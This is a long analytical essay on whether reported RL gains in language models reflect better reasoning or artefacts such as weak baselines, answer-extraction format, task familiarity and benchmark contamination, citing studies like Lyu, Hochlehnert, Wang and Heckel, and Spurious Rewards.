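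Even 64.3% may be too low a starting point. In Liu and colleagues' harness, the base model scored 69.0% with the best prompt they found, which was the question alone. This reduces Oat-Zero-7B's gain there to 11.0 points. They included this higher baseline in their results because they thought it reflected the base model's capabilities more faithfully. Their paper is a good example of how to report such a gain, since it gives both this figure and the 29-point improvement with Qwen's template.

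The gain also appears on other tests in Hochlehnert and colleagues' study. Oat-Zero-7B scored 34.4% on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, compared with 17.3% for the base model. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the scores were 43.8% and 29.0%. Qwen's own Instruct model scored higher than Oat-Zero on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning alone may be enough to beat current RL methods here, but Qwen's developers trained that model with RL as well as SFT, so its score doesn't support this conclusion.

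RL improved distilled models less. The three Open-RS models were trained with RL from the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the distilled model and the models trained from it in the same way, Open-RS showed no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, also trained from the distilled model, still showed a clear gain, rising from 84.9% to 87.8% on MATH-500 and by larger amounts on harder tests.

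### Choosing settings for each model

Evaluation settings vary widely between papers. Liu and colleagues tested Oat-Zero with greedy decoding, one output per question and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The DeepScaleR team used a temperature of 0.6, 16 outputs per question and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. A difference between scores from two papers can therefore reflect differences in settings as well as the effect of training.

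Hochlehnert and colleagues varied one setting at a time on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p over the same range moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures produced the best scores but also more variation between runs. Scores on small tests such as AIME vary a lot from one random seed or computer to another, so some of the differences between settings are probably due to chance.

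The sweeps show that settings can produce differences as large as many reported RL gains, but they can't show that base models are more sensitive to settings, because all nine models were distilled, fine-tuned or RL-tuned. Templates have been tested on both kinds of model. The tuned models did best with their own chat template and a mathematics instruction, and worse with the bare question, whereas the Qwen2.5-Math base models did best with the bare question. Using one prompt for both will often put one of them at a disadvantage.

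Shorter output limits also lowered accuracy in a sweep on DeepScaleR and two distilled models. A generous limit for every model would avoid this, but some models can't support one. The Qwen2.5-Math models can handle only about 4,000 tokens at once, so Hochlehnert and colleagues limited them to 4,096 and gave the others 32,768.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across all benchmarks. If researchers instead pick the best of eleven temperatures on a 30-problem test, the result will look good partly by luck. They also have much more reason to search for settings that suit their own new model than the baseline, so a paper should list the settings tried for each.

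### A baseline of 3.3%

A standardised evaluation can also get a baseline badly wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues give a MATH-500 score of 3.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the general-purpose base model, and 0.0% on both years of AIME. The other scores in their table make it hard to believe that 3.3% reflects the model's ability:

| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Base | *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
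| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3 | 12.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 77.9 | 77.1 |

The Instruct version scores about 20 points lower at 1.5B than at 7B, while the base version scores 61 points lower. The mathematics-specialised 1.5B base model scored 51.7%, which is 48 points higher than the general 1.5B base model. Specialised training could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

The RL-tuned model's result is also suspicious. After RL on mathematics, it still solved only 12.0% of the problems, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points between runs. Random sampling alone should produce a standard deviation of less than two points on 500 problems. The larger variation could occur if the model follows the expected format only some of the time, or if the prompt template differs from the one used in its training.

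This base model most likely scored 3.3% because the prompt didn't get it to answer in a form the harness could score. Hochlehnert and colleagues used no solved examples, whereas Qwen's developers use them when they test base models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the mathematics-specialised 1.5B model scored 50.4% with four examples and 21.2% with DeepSeek-R1's template, so the prompt alone could well make a difference of tens of points. An essay that used the 3.3% as its corrected baseline would attribute 54 points to the Instruct model's training, repeating the mistake that Chandak and colleagues complained about.

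Other researchers can check this explanation by reading the model outputs that Hochlehnert and colleagues published. If most of the failed answers continue the question or break off unfinished, the 3.3% score is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability. If they are complete solutions with wrong results, the model is as weak as the score suggests. Researchers could also retest the model with four solved examples in the prompt, which would take very little computing time for a model of this size.

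## Did the answers improve, or only their format?

If an extractor reads only boxed answers, RL that teaches a model to box its answers raises the score, even if the answers are no better. The problem is easiest to see on multiple-choice tests, which evaluation harnesses score in two different ways.

### Comparing probabilities or reading text

In log-likelihood scoring, the harness shows the model the question and the options, followed by a cue such as "Answer:", and records the option with the highest probability. If the model gives B a probability of 5%, A, C and D 1% each, and the other 92% to tokens that might begin an explanation, the harness records B. As Lyu notes, the widely used lm-evaluation-harness scores MMLU this way by default, so better answer formatting can't raise a model's MMLU score under that default.

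This method suits base models because they don't have to follow an instruction or stop at the right point. But it can put an RL-tuned model at a disadvantage. If RL taught the model to work through a problem before answering, the harness scores its answer without that step, so a real improvement in reasoning may hardly affect the score.

The other method is to let the model write and then extract the answer from the text. The model can reason first, but the score now depends on the extractor, and the RL-tuned model often has the advantage because its training rewarded answers in a form that a similar program could read. Most developers seem to use this method when they test reasoning models outside mathematics and code. In a non-systematic sample of 18 recent releases, Lyu found 17 sets of such multiple-choice results. Thirteen came from generated text and one from log-likelihoods, and the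 developers didn't explain how they got the other three.

### Four gains from the same outputs

To measure how much of a gain depends on the extractor, Lyu generated each model's outputs once and scored them twice. The first score used a harness extractor copied from public evaluation or training code. The second used a fixed extractor that Lyu wrote to treat both models alike. This extractor accepts an answer in a typeset box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or in a few other explicit forms, and it marks the question wrong if it finds no answer.

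Call the harness extractor h and the fixed extractor ω, and let acc(m, e) be the accuracy of model m according to extractor e. Then

reported gain = acc(RL, h) − acc(base, h),

fixed-extractor gain = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω),

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain,

and the format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain.

The question about Anna's running speed came from a comparison of Qwen2.5-7B with its *SimpleRL-Zoo* version on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. The prompt asked for the answer in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes reported a gain of 30.6 points, while the fixed extractor found 9.8. The format gain is the difference, 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Other public extractors gave different results on exactly the same text:

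| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or another explicit statement | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The last box, then the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | "Answer:" followed by a letter | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the RL-tuned model's. In 43 of those 56, Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct answer, usually because the model had written the chosen option on its own line. Counting these answers raises the base model from 78.4% to 87.0%, while the RL-tuned model stays at about 88%. Language models graded the full outputs for 80 of the questions and scored both models at 90%. RL therefore seems to have improved the answers by about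 a point or not at all, and nearly all of the 30.6 points seem to have come from format.

The loss of 1.8 points is just as misleading, because an extractor that misses answers can hide a gain. OpenAI's own prompt for simple-evals includes an instruction to write an "Answer:" line, but Lyu's prompts did not, and the RL-tuned models had learned to put their answers in boxes instead. In 14 of the 25 comparisons outside mathematics where the fixed extractor could read both models' answers, simple-evals scored the RL-tuned model at exactly 0%.

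### The pooled result

Lyu repeated the test on seven pairs of models, with two prompts and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics: ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro (a harder test with up to ten options per question). Each comparison covers one pair on one benchmark, with one prompt and one harness extractor. The main result uses 46 comparisons in which the harness extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed extractor found an answer in at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for the two models. All 46 came from four pairs of 7B models.

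The gains reported with the harness extractors averaged 22.5 points, while those measured with the fixed extractor averaged 4.0. Lyu divided the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains, so that comparisons with tiny gains would not dominate, and got a format share of 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%).

The cause is a change in where the models write their answers. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the output contained a box 27% of the time for base models and 58% of the time for RL-tuned models. The base models gave most of their other answers in a sentence, which a box-only extractor can't read. The difference was wider on questions where neither model reached the length limit (35% for base models and 82% for RL-tuned models), so truncated outputs don't explain it.

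The share depends on which comparisons and extractors are included. It falls to 75% if we include every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain. The two box-only extractors, which use the same basic rule, account for 89% of the total reported gain. The share was 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also reads answers in the text.

Mistakes by the fixed extractor could also have produced the result. To check this, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 outputs without seeing the answer key or which model wrote each one, and a third settled their disagreements. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, the readers chose the same letter 98.6% of the time. They also found answers that it missed, and these were more often correct for the RL-tuned models, which lowered the share of the gain attributed to format to 77%. This is good evidence that format explains most of the gain on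 these pairs, although all three readers were Claude models and no person checked the outputs.

### Where format explained little

The result did not hold for the one larger pair with enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, another RL recipe. There the format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. When the prompt asked for a box, the base model wrote one 99% of the time, so a box-only extractor could read its answers. When the prompt didn't ask, the DAPO model used a box in only 15% of its outputs. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7B and below. But this pair also came from a different lab and used a different training recipe, so we can't tell whether size made the difference.

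Format gain was also close to zero on the free-form mathematics of GSM8K and MATH-500. The RL-tuned models improved on these benchmarks, and both they and the base models boxed nearly all their answers. Across eight comparisons, the average gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. Lyu's results therefore give no reason to dismiss the mathematics gains in the previous section.

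The prompt can greatly change the format share. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its *SimpleRL-Zoo* version on MMLU, Lyu's two main prompts gave format shares of 86% and 88%, but a prompt from an earlier pilot gave 31%. With the pilot prompt, the base model failed to state a readable answer in 45% of its outputs, compared with 24% for the RL-tuned model. When they did answer, their accuracies were almost equal, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the improvement measured with the fixed extractor came from the RL-tuned model giving an answer more often.

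The fixed extractor can fail too. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, RL moved answers out of the places the extractor checks, and the measured score fell by 19 points. Among outputs with extractable answers, the RL-tuned model was slightly more accurate than the base model. The rule requiring similar extraction rates excluded this pilot from the main result.

Lyu did not reproduce any published gain, so the 82% can't be subtracted from the figures in other papers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reported that RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. On Lyu's outputs, the fixed extractor gave 53.6% for the base model and 57.4% for the RL-tuned one. The RL-tuned scores nearly match, but the base scores are almost 16 points apart, which is what an unsuitable test of the base model would produce. Boxes are unlikely to explain the gap, because the *SimpleRL-Zoo* team used a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's,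 which can read answers in the text. The team also describes sampling at temperature 1.0, which may have hurt the base model more than the RL-tuned one.

Lyu is the only author of this study, and one research group released all four pairs. Three of the four start from Qwen models and supply almost all of the reported gain. Lyu has released the code and test questions and offers the full outputs on request, so others can rescore the outputs without a GPU. Until someone does, I would treat the 82% as a good measurement of four pairs rather than an estimate for RL in general.

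### Strict and lenient scoring

Two other studies from 2026 trained their own models and found large format gains within mathematics. Both compared strict scoring, which requires the correct answer in the requested format, with lenient scoring, which also accepts a correct answer elsewhere in the response. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) started from Instruct models, not base models, and trained them on GSM8K to write the final answer after four hash signs.

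| Starting model | Strict, before | Strict, after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1 | 75.4 | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2 | 41.5 | +31.3 | +5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 65.6 | 85.4 | +19.8 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7 | 91.6 | +13.9 | −0.2 |

Rewording the prompt raised the small Qwen model's strict score before RL from 11.1% to 54.4%. It also cut the strict gain from RL to 20.1 points, while the lenient gain stayed at about 4 points. The lenient gain is the better guide here to how much the answers improved.

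The last number in an output may not be the model's answer, so Chang and colleagues had two people judge what final answer each of 625 sampled outputs from three experiments gave. For the small Qwen model, the estimated gain was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how unclear cases were counted. The range from sampling uncertainty was much wider, from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30. The human check therefore can't show that the answers improved, but it does show that the strict scorer overstated the improvement by at least 34 points.

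Lyu, by contrast, found almost no format gain in mathematics, probably because Qwen models already put mathematical answers in boxes but rarely after hash signs. When Chang and colleagues asked for and rewarded boxes instead of hash signs, the small Qwen model's strict gain fell from 69.1 points to 6.9. SmolLM2 was poor at both formats at the start and gained about 30 points with each. The expected format gain thus depends on whether the starting model already uses the format that the extractor reads. This would also explain why RL produced so little format gain in the 32B base model, which already boxed its answers when asked.

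Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same effect inside a model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they call the base model, by rewarding correct answers written in a box or between answer tags. They tracked the changes with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that RL strengthened were mostly active on layout, such as step breaks and the marks around an answer, and on arithmetic operators.

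They then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activity while it wrote, without changing its weights. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the RL-tuned model's 17.5%. Lenient accuracy rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, which could be chance on a test of this size. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that these features control whether the model presents its answer in the rewarded form.

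Du and colleagues measured larger gains after another 2,000 steps, with strict accuracy rising from 5.0% to 40.8% and lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Format accounts for about 25 of the 36 points gained in strict accuracy, and the other 11 look like better answers. Features strengthened mostly within the first 50 steps, whereas reasoning improved slowly. A short RL run may therefore be a poor guide to what a model can learn from a long one.

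### What remains of transfer to other subjects

If RL on mathematics also improves answers about law or biology, it has taught the model something more general than mathematics. But format gain can also raise scores in those subjects, because a habit of boxing answers carries over to any subject. Much of the transfer was format even between two mathematics tests. When Du and colleagues trained on GSM8K, strict accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3.

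With Lyu's fixed extractor, the gain outside mathematics was 4.0 points, but in comparisons chosen for their large reported gains. Across all 100 multiple-choice comparisons outside mathematics where the extractor could read answers from both models, the average gain was about 1.6 points. That suggests a little transfer at most, and part of the gain may come from models stating an answer more often.

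*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, also found limited transfer. It tested 18 RL-tuned models and their starting checkpoints on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the areas each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Most of the starting checkpoints were instruction-tuned or distilled models, which can usually present an answer properly, so their formatting probably had less room to improve than that of pure base models.

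The released models differed in their training data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Using the same RL settings, they trained one on mathematics problems, one on code and one on questions that depend on knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped reliably with the knowledge questions. This controlled test is better evidence than the survey, although it covers only RL on a small distilled model and can't show which gains would transfer between domains if RL started from a base model.

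Results vary widely between models. DeepScaleR gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, which started from a base model for code, gained 30.1 points within its training area and lost 23.3 outside it. Some of a change this large could easily come from answers becoming easier or harder to extract. Rescoring the model's outputs with a second extractor would show how much of the loss is due to extraction.

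*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks in only some of them. Lyu cites it as evidence that RL-tuned models transfer better than supervised fine-tuned models. That can be true even if RL adds little outside its training area, since a model that keeps its old abilities will outperform one that loses them.

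### When a learned format is useful

A format gain can still be useful, because many programs have to find a model's answer automatically and may be unable to use a correct answer in the wrong place. In Lyu's tests with a prompt that asked for a boxed answer, the base models boxed 45% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read, and the RL-tuned models boxed 70%. That is a real improvement for a program that reads boxes. But a sentence or an example in the prompt may achieve much of it, and the gain is not evidence that the model reasons better.

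It also matters whether the model learned to follow format instructions or only to use one format. Chang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which before RL wrote its answer after four hash signs in 95% of outputs when asked to. They then ran RL with boxed answers five times with different random seeds, and asked for hash signs again. In four runs, the share of outputs with the requested format fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the outputs that lacked it had a box instead. In the fifth, the share rose by 2.5 points. A benchmark that uses only boxed answers would not measure this damage, but a program that reads the answer after the hash signs would fail on many questions.

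The conflict is not always this large. When Chang and colleagues trained OLMo-2 with JSON and XML, standard data formats that it already handled more than 97% of the time, the choice of training format changed its compliance by less than a percentage point.

A model can also use the requested format but put the wrong answer in it. One model, trained on GSM8K to write its final answer after hash signs, was then tested on the 500 harder problems of MATH-500. In 67 outputs, it put the correct answer in a box and then a wrong one after the hash signs. In one of these, it worked out −50 but wrote 50 after the hash signs.

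## Does the gap remain when both models are first trained on the task?

Task familiarity is practice with a type of test. A model that has practised on competition mathematics may have learned to put its answer in the expected place, write out a full solution, stop once it has an answer, and try the methods that usually work. Familiarity differs from contamination, which means that the benchmark's own questions or answers were in the training data. A model can have plenty of practice with multiple-choice exams without having seen any MMLU questions. RL on mathematics provides a lot of practice, so an RL-tuned model may beat its base model on a mathematics test partly because it is more familiar with such tests.

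### The same practice for every model

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) don't regard training a model on the test task as cheating. Some developers add instruction data to pretraining, and others choose their pretraining data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Outsiders can't easily detect or prevent this, so the paper proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it, which is now called train-before-test. It compares this to altitude training, which helped some runners at the 1968 Mexico City Olympics and which the organizers let everyone do.

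The study covered 56 base models, the newest of them from 2024. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before and after November 2023, using the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After every model was fine-tuned on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, or about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, the lead shrank to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

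To check the method, the researchers created an advantage whose cause they knew. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, and the copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Another experiment separated familiarity with the question format from contamination. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had no clear lead when the harness compared the probabilities they gave to each answer's full text. When it presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Leaked questions would probably have helped in both versions, so practice with lettered options is the better explanation.

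Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning every model separately for every benchmark. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the models. τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without this fine-tuning to 0.76 with it, which means that agreement between two benchmarks rose from about 76% of model pairs to 88%.

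Their models included instruction-tuned versions, and practice sometimes helped these more than the base models. In one question-answering ranking, the base version of Gemma-2-9B came first before practice and the instruction-tuned version came 17th. After practice, the instruction-tuned version came second. Zhang and colleagues call the score after practice a model's potential. They still recommend ordinary testing to judge whether a model is ready to use.

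### One labelled question, then majority votes

Fine-tuning needs training examples, and some benchmarks, such as AIME, don't come with any. The choice of examples can also change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Many RL gains are smaller than that, so the choice of examples could determine whether RL appears to have helped.

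Their alternative, test-time RL alignment (TTRA), uses the benchmark's own questions but almost none of its answers. They apply its two stages to both base and tuned models.

In the first stage, the model is trained on a single question with a known answer. For MATH-500, Wang and Heckel picked a random question from the easiest level and ran 100 steps of RL on it, with 32 answers per step. This should teach the model what kind of answer the test requires.

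Such training can have a surprisingly large effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its MATH-500 score rose almost as much as it did after training on 1,209 problems, though this is the experiment whose low starting score Chandak and colleagues questioned. The base model could usually do every step of the sail problem except the final cube root, and the answer key was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7), so the problem can hardly have taught it much mathematics. Even 20 steps of training that encouraged varied outputs and ignored whether answers were correct raised the score from 36.0% to 63.4%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 5 points from the sail problem.

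In the second stage of TTRA, the model is trained on the rest of the benchmark without the answer key. It generates 32 answers to each question, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. If 14 of them give "12", ten give "15", and the other eight are all different, the 14 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, even if the correct answer is 15. This stage has 300 steps with four questions each, or a little over two passes through MATH-500. Wang and Heckel took the idea from *TTRL* (2025), which reports that a model trained this way can become more accurate than the majority votes it started with.

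Rewarding the majority answer can also make a model worse. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the correct answer is not always the most common one, especially on complex problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result: if the most common answer is wrong, training rewards it, and its share of the votes grows over successive rounds.

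Wang and Heckel saw a severe case on a clinical test with four possible diagnoses. When they skipped the first stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. It scored 25.0%, the same as a model that always gives one diagnosis, because the score is an average over the four conditions. Training first on labelled cases, one for each diagnosis, prevented this. The method also doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs can look different, so a majority vote means little.

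### How much of the gap remained

Wang and Heckel applied TTRA to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models tuned from it with RL, SFT or both, including Oat-Zero and the *SimpleRL-Zoo* model. In published results, the tuned models scored 27.07 points higher than the base model on average. After TTRA, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the tuned ones. The average gap was also small for the 1.5B models and on harder competition problems.

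The 27 points overstate the effect of practice because the scores before TTRA came from different papers, while the scores after it came from one harness. Wang and Heckel took the base model's score from Liu and colleagues, whose results for that model depended heavily on the prompt. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' harness, the *SimpleRL-Zoo* model and Oat-Zero led the base model by only about 13 and 15 points on MATH-500. Practice probably closed a gap of about that size for these two models, and better prompts and settings would have closed the rest. Testing every model directly in Wang and Heckel's own harness would have settled this.

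The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead after TTRA. Wang and Heckel suggest that imitating a strong teacher can improve reasoning in a way that brief training on the task can't match. The true lead may be larger than they measured, because they limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which is tight for a distilled model.

For Llama, they give results for one pair of models, Liu and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B with question-and-answer pretraining and its RL-tuned version.

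| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after TTRA | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after TTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| RL-tuned model | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The pattern is similar for the Llama pair, though the RL-tuned model still has a visible advantage after both models are trained on the task. An unsuitable template probably caused much of the original gap. The RL-tuned model scored lower after the additional training, perhaps because Wang and Heckel also changed the prompt it had been trained with. One pair is weak evidence about Llama models in general.

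Because TTRA trains on the test questions, a model might memorise their answers instead of getting better at that type of test. Wang and Heckel checked this by applying TTRA to 250 questions from MATH-500 and testing the models on the other 250. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the unseen half, so answers memorised during TTRA can't explain most of the improvement. The check used models with 3B parameters or fewer, and it doesn't show whether MATH-500 was in the pretraining data, because that would have raised accuracy on both halves.

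The results were also stable across three random choices of the labelled question, with the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B changing by less than a point. This isn't quite a fair comparison with the 16-point variation in SFT, since the three questions came from one benchmark and the SFT examples came from four very different collections. But the stability does remove one choice that a researcher could get wrong. TTRA was also faster than practice by SFT for a small model on GSM8K, taking 6.6 times as long as direct testing, compared with about 32 times for SFT.

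### What equal scores after practice imply

For most of the Qwen models, the RL-tuned and base versions have nearly the same accuracy once both have practised the task. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect task familiarity and not a difference in reasoning ability. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the base model's practice included RL. On MATH-500, it generated about 42,000 answers during the two stages of practice and learned from rewards on them. The similar scores therefore show that a short RL run with one labelled question can achieve about as much on this test as the published recipes did, not that RL did nothing.

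Practice may also improve more than familiarity with the task. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. The correct answer wins the vote, and training can raise its share from 40% towards 100%. The model may already have been fully familiar with the task, and training may have reduced the mistakes in its working. Whether this counts as better reasoning depends partly on the definition, but calling it "task familiarity" is misleading.

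If a better prompt or a few solved examples close the gap, the base model could already perform that well as released. Closing the gap by fine-tuning supports this conclusion less strongly because fine-tuning changes the weights. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call few-shot prompting a weaker form of adaptation than fine-tuning, so a gap that remains after prompting may still close after fine-tuning on the task.

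On hard problems, such changes seem to recover only part of the gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to Qwen3-4B-Base and raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. Forcing the unmodified base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-tuned model's usual first word, raised its accuracy to 13.23%, which recovered about 35% of the gain. Power sampling, which favours whole solutions that have a high probability under the base model, added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 for three base models but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. They recovered 90.5% of the AIME gain by using the RL-tuned model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This shows that RL changed the model's first choice at relatively few positions, but the method needs the RL-tuned model to supply those tokens,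 so it doesn't show that the base model could have done as well alone.

TTRA is most useful for testing claims about a particular recipe. A team might credit its gain to a large set of training problems or a new algorithm. If the base model catches up after brief practice, neither was necessary for that gain on that benchmark. The same result would also count against a claim that the recipe taught reasoning that a short, simple RL run could not.

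Training both models on the task first can't refute the claim that an RL-tuned model works better as released, because people use the released base model without that extra training. It also can't refute the claim that RL improves reasoning, because the extra training is itself RL. Results on 1.5B to 7B models don't show what a much longer RL run could add to a larger model.

A gap that remains after both models are trained on the task is better evidence that the original RL added something. But as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge, this adjustment works only if every model has been trained on the task so much that further training would make no difference. Wang and Heckel stopped after a fixed number of steps, so the 5.8-point gap that remained for Llama on MATH-500 may be a lasting benefit of the original RL, or the base model may have needed more training on the task. Training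 both models on it for longer would help to show which.

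## Was the benchmark in the training data?

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training. MATH was released in 2021, so the MATH-500 problems and their solutions were on the web well before the Qwen2.5 models were trained. Contamination can inflate the gain from RL even though RL starts from the contaminated model, because a base model can memorise an answer and still give it only some of the time. Suppose it has memorised the answers to 100 of 500 questions and gives them in 40% of its attempts. If RL raises this to 90%, its benchmark score rises by 10 points, even if it is no better at solving problems it hasn't seen.

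### Rewards from coin flips

*Spurious Rewards* is the main reason researchers suspect that something like this happens in practice. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RL algorithm. GRPO draws several answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become +1, −1, +1 and −1. Answers with positive values then become more probable and the others less probable. The experiment varied what earned a reward:

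| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the base model often gave | +24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues point out that the model's answers being mostly correct wouldn't explain this, because under GRPO the penalised answers would be mostly correct as well as the rewarded ones.

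The figures depend on the version. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a blog post by the co-author Nathan Lambert, gave gains of 24.6 points for correct rewards and 15.8 for random ones. The June 2025 version of the paper and the 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues both give 29.1 and 21.4. The time of measurement may explain some of the spread. The paper's breakdown after 150 of 300 training steps implies gains of 28.8 for correct rewards, which is the figure in an earlier abstract, and 15.6 for random ones. All the gains in the paper start from the disputed 49.4% baseline.

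Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except, in some cases, the random one. The OLMo2 models showed clear improvement only with correct rewards, and the Llama models gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. Something in Qwen's pretraining therefore seems to affect how the models respond to these rewards.

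### Completing the questions from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested whether Qwen had memorized the benchmark by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and letting them continue. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. A model seems unlikely to guess so many endings, so this is strong evidence that the questions were in Qwen's training data. It doesn't directly show that Qwen had memorized the answers, though pages with MATH problems often include solutions.

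The researchers also built RandomCalculation, a generator of new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as lasting gains from correct rewards but not from random or wrong ones. We would expect this if contamination explained the gains on MATH-500, but the new problems also differ in kind from MATH-500. If random rewards strengthen a habit that helps with competition problems but not with plain calculation, they wouldn't improve scores on RandomCalculation even without contamination.

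Two other results make it less convincing that contamination is the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which stored final answers can't explain. But when they retold the questions as different stories, the model stopped writing Python code to solve them. It may have learned both some of the answers and how to respond to familiar kinds of question.

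The second result comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which repeated the coin-flip experiment. Random rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but added little to its Instruct version, although both had the same pretraining. Perhaps the training that produced the Instruct version had already made the memorized answers easy to produce. But part of the base model's gain may have come from learning to work with Qwen's chat template, which sharply lowered base models' scores in this study too.

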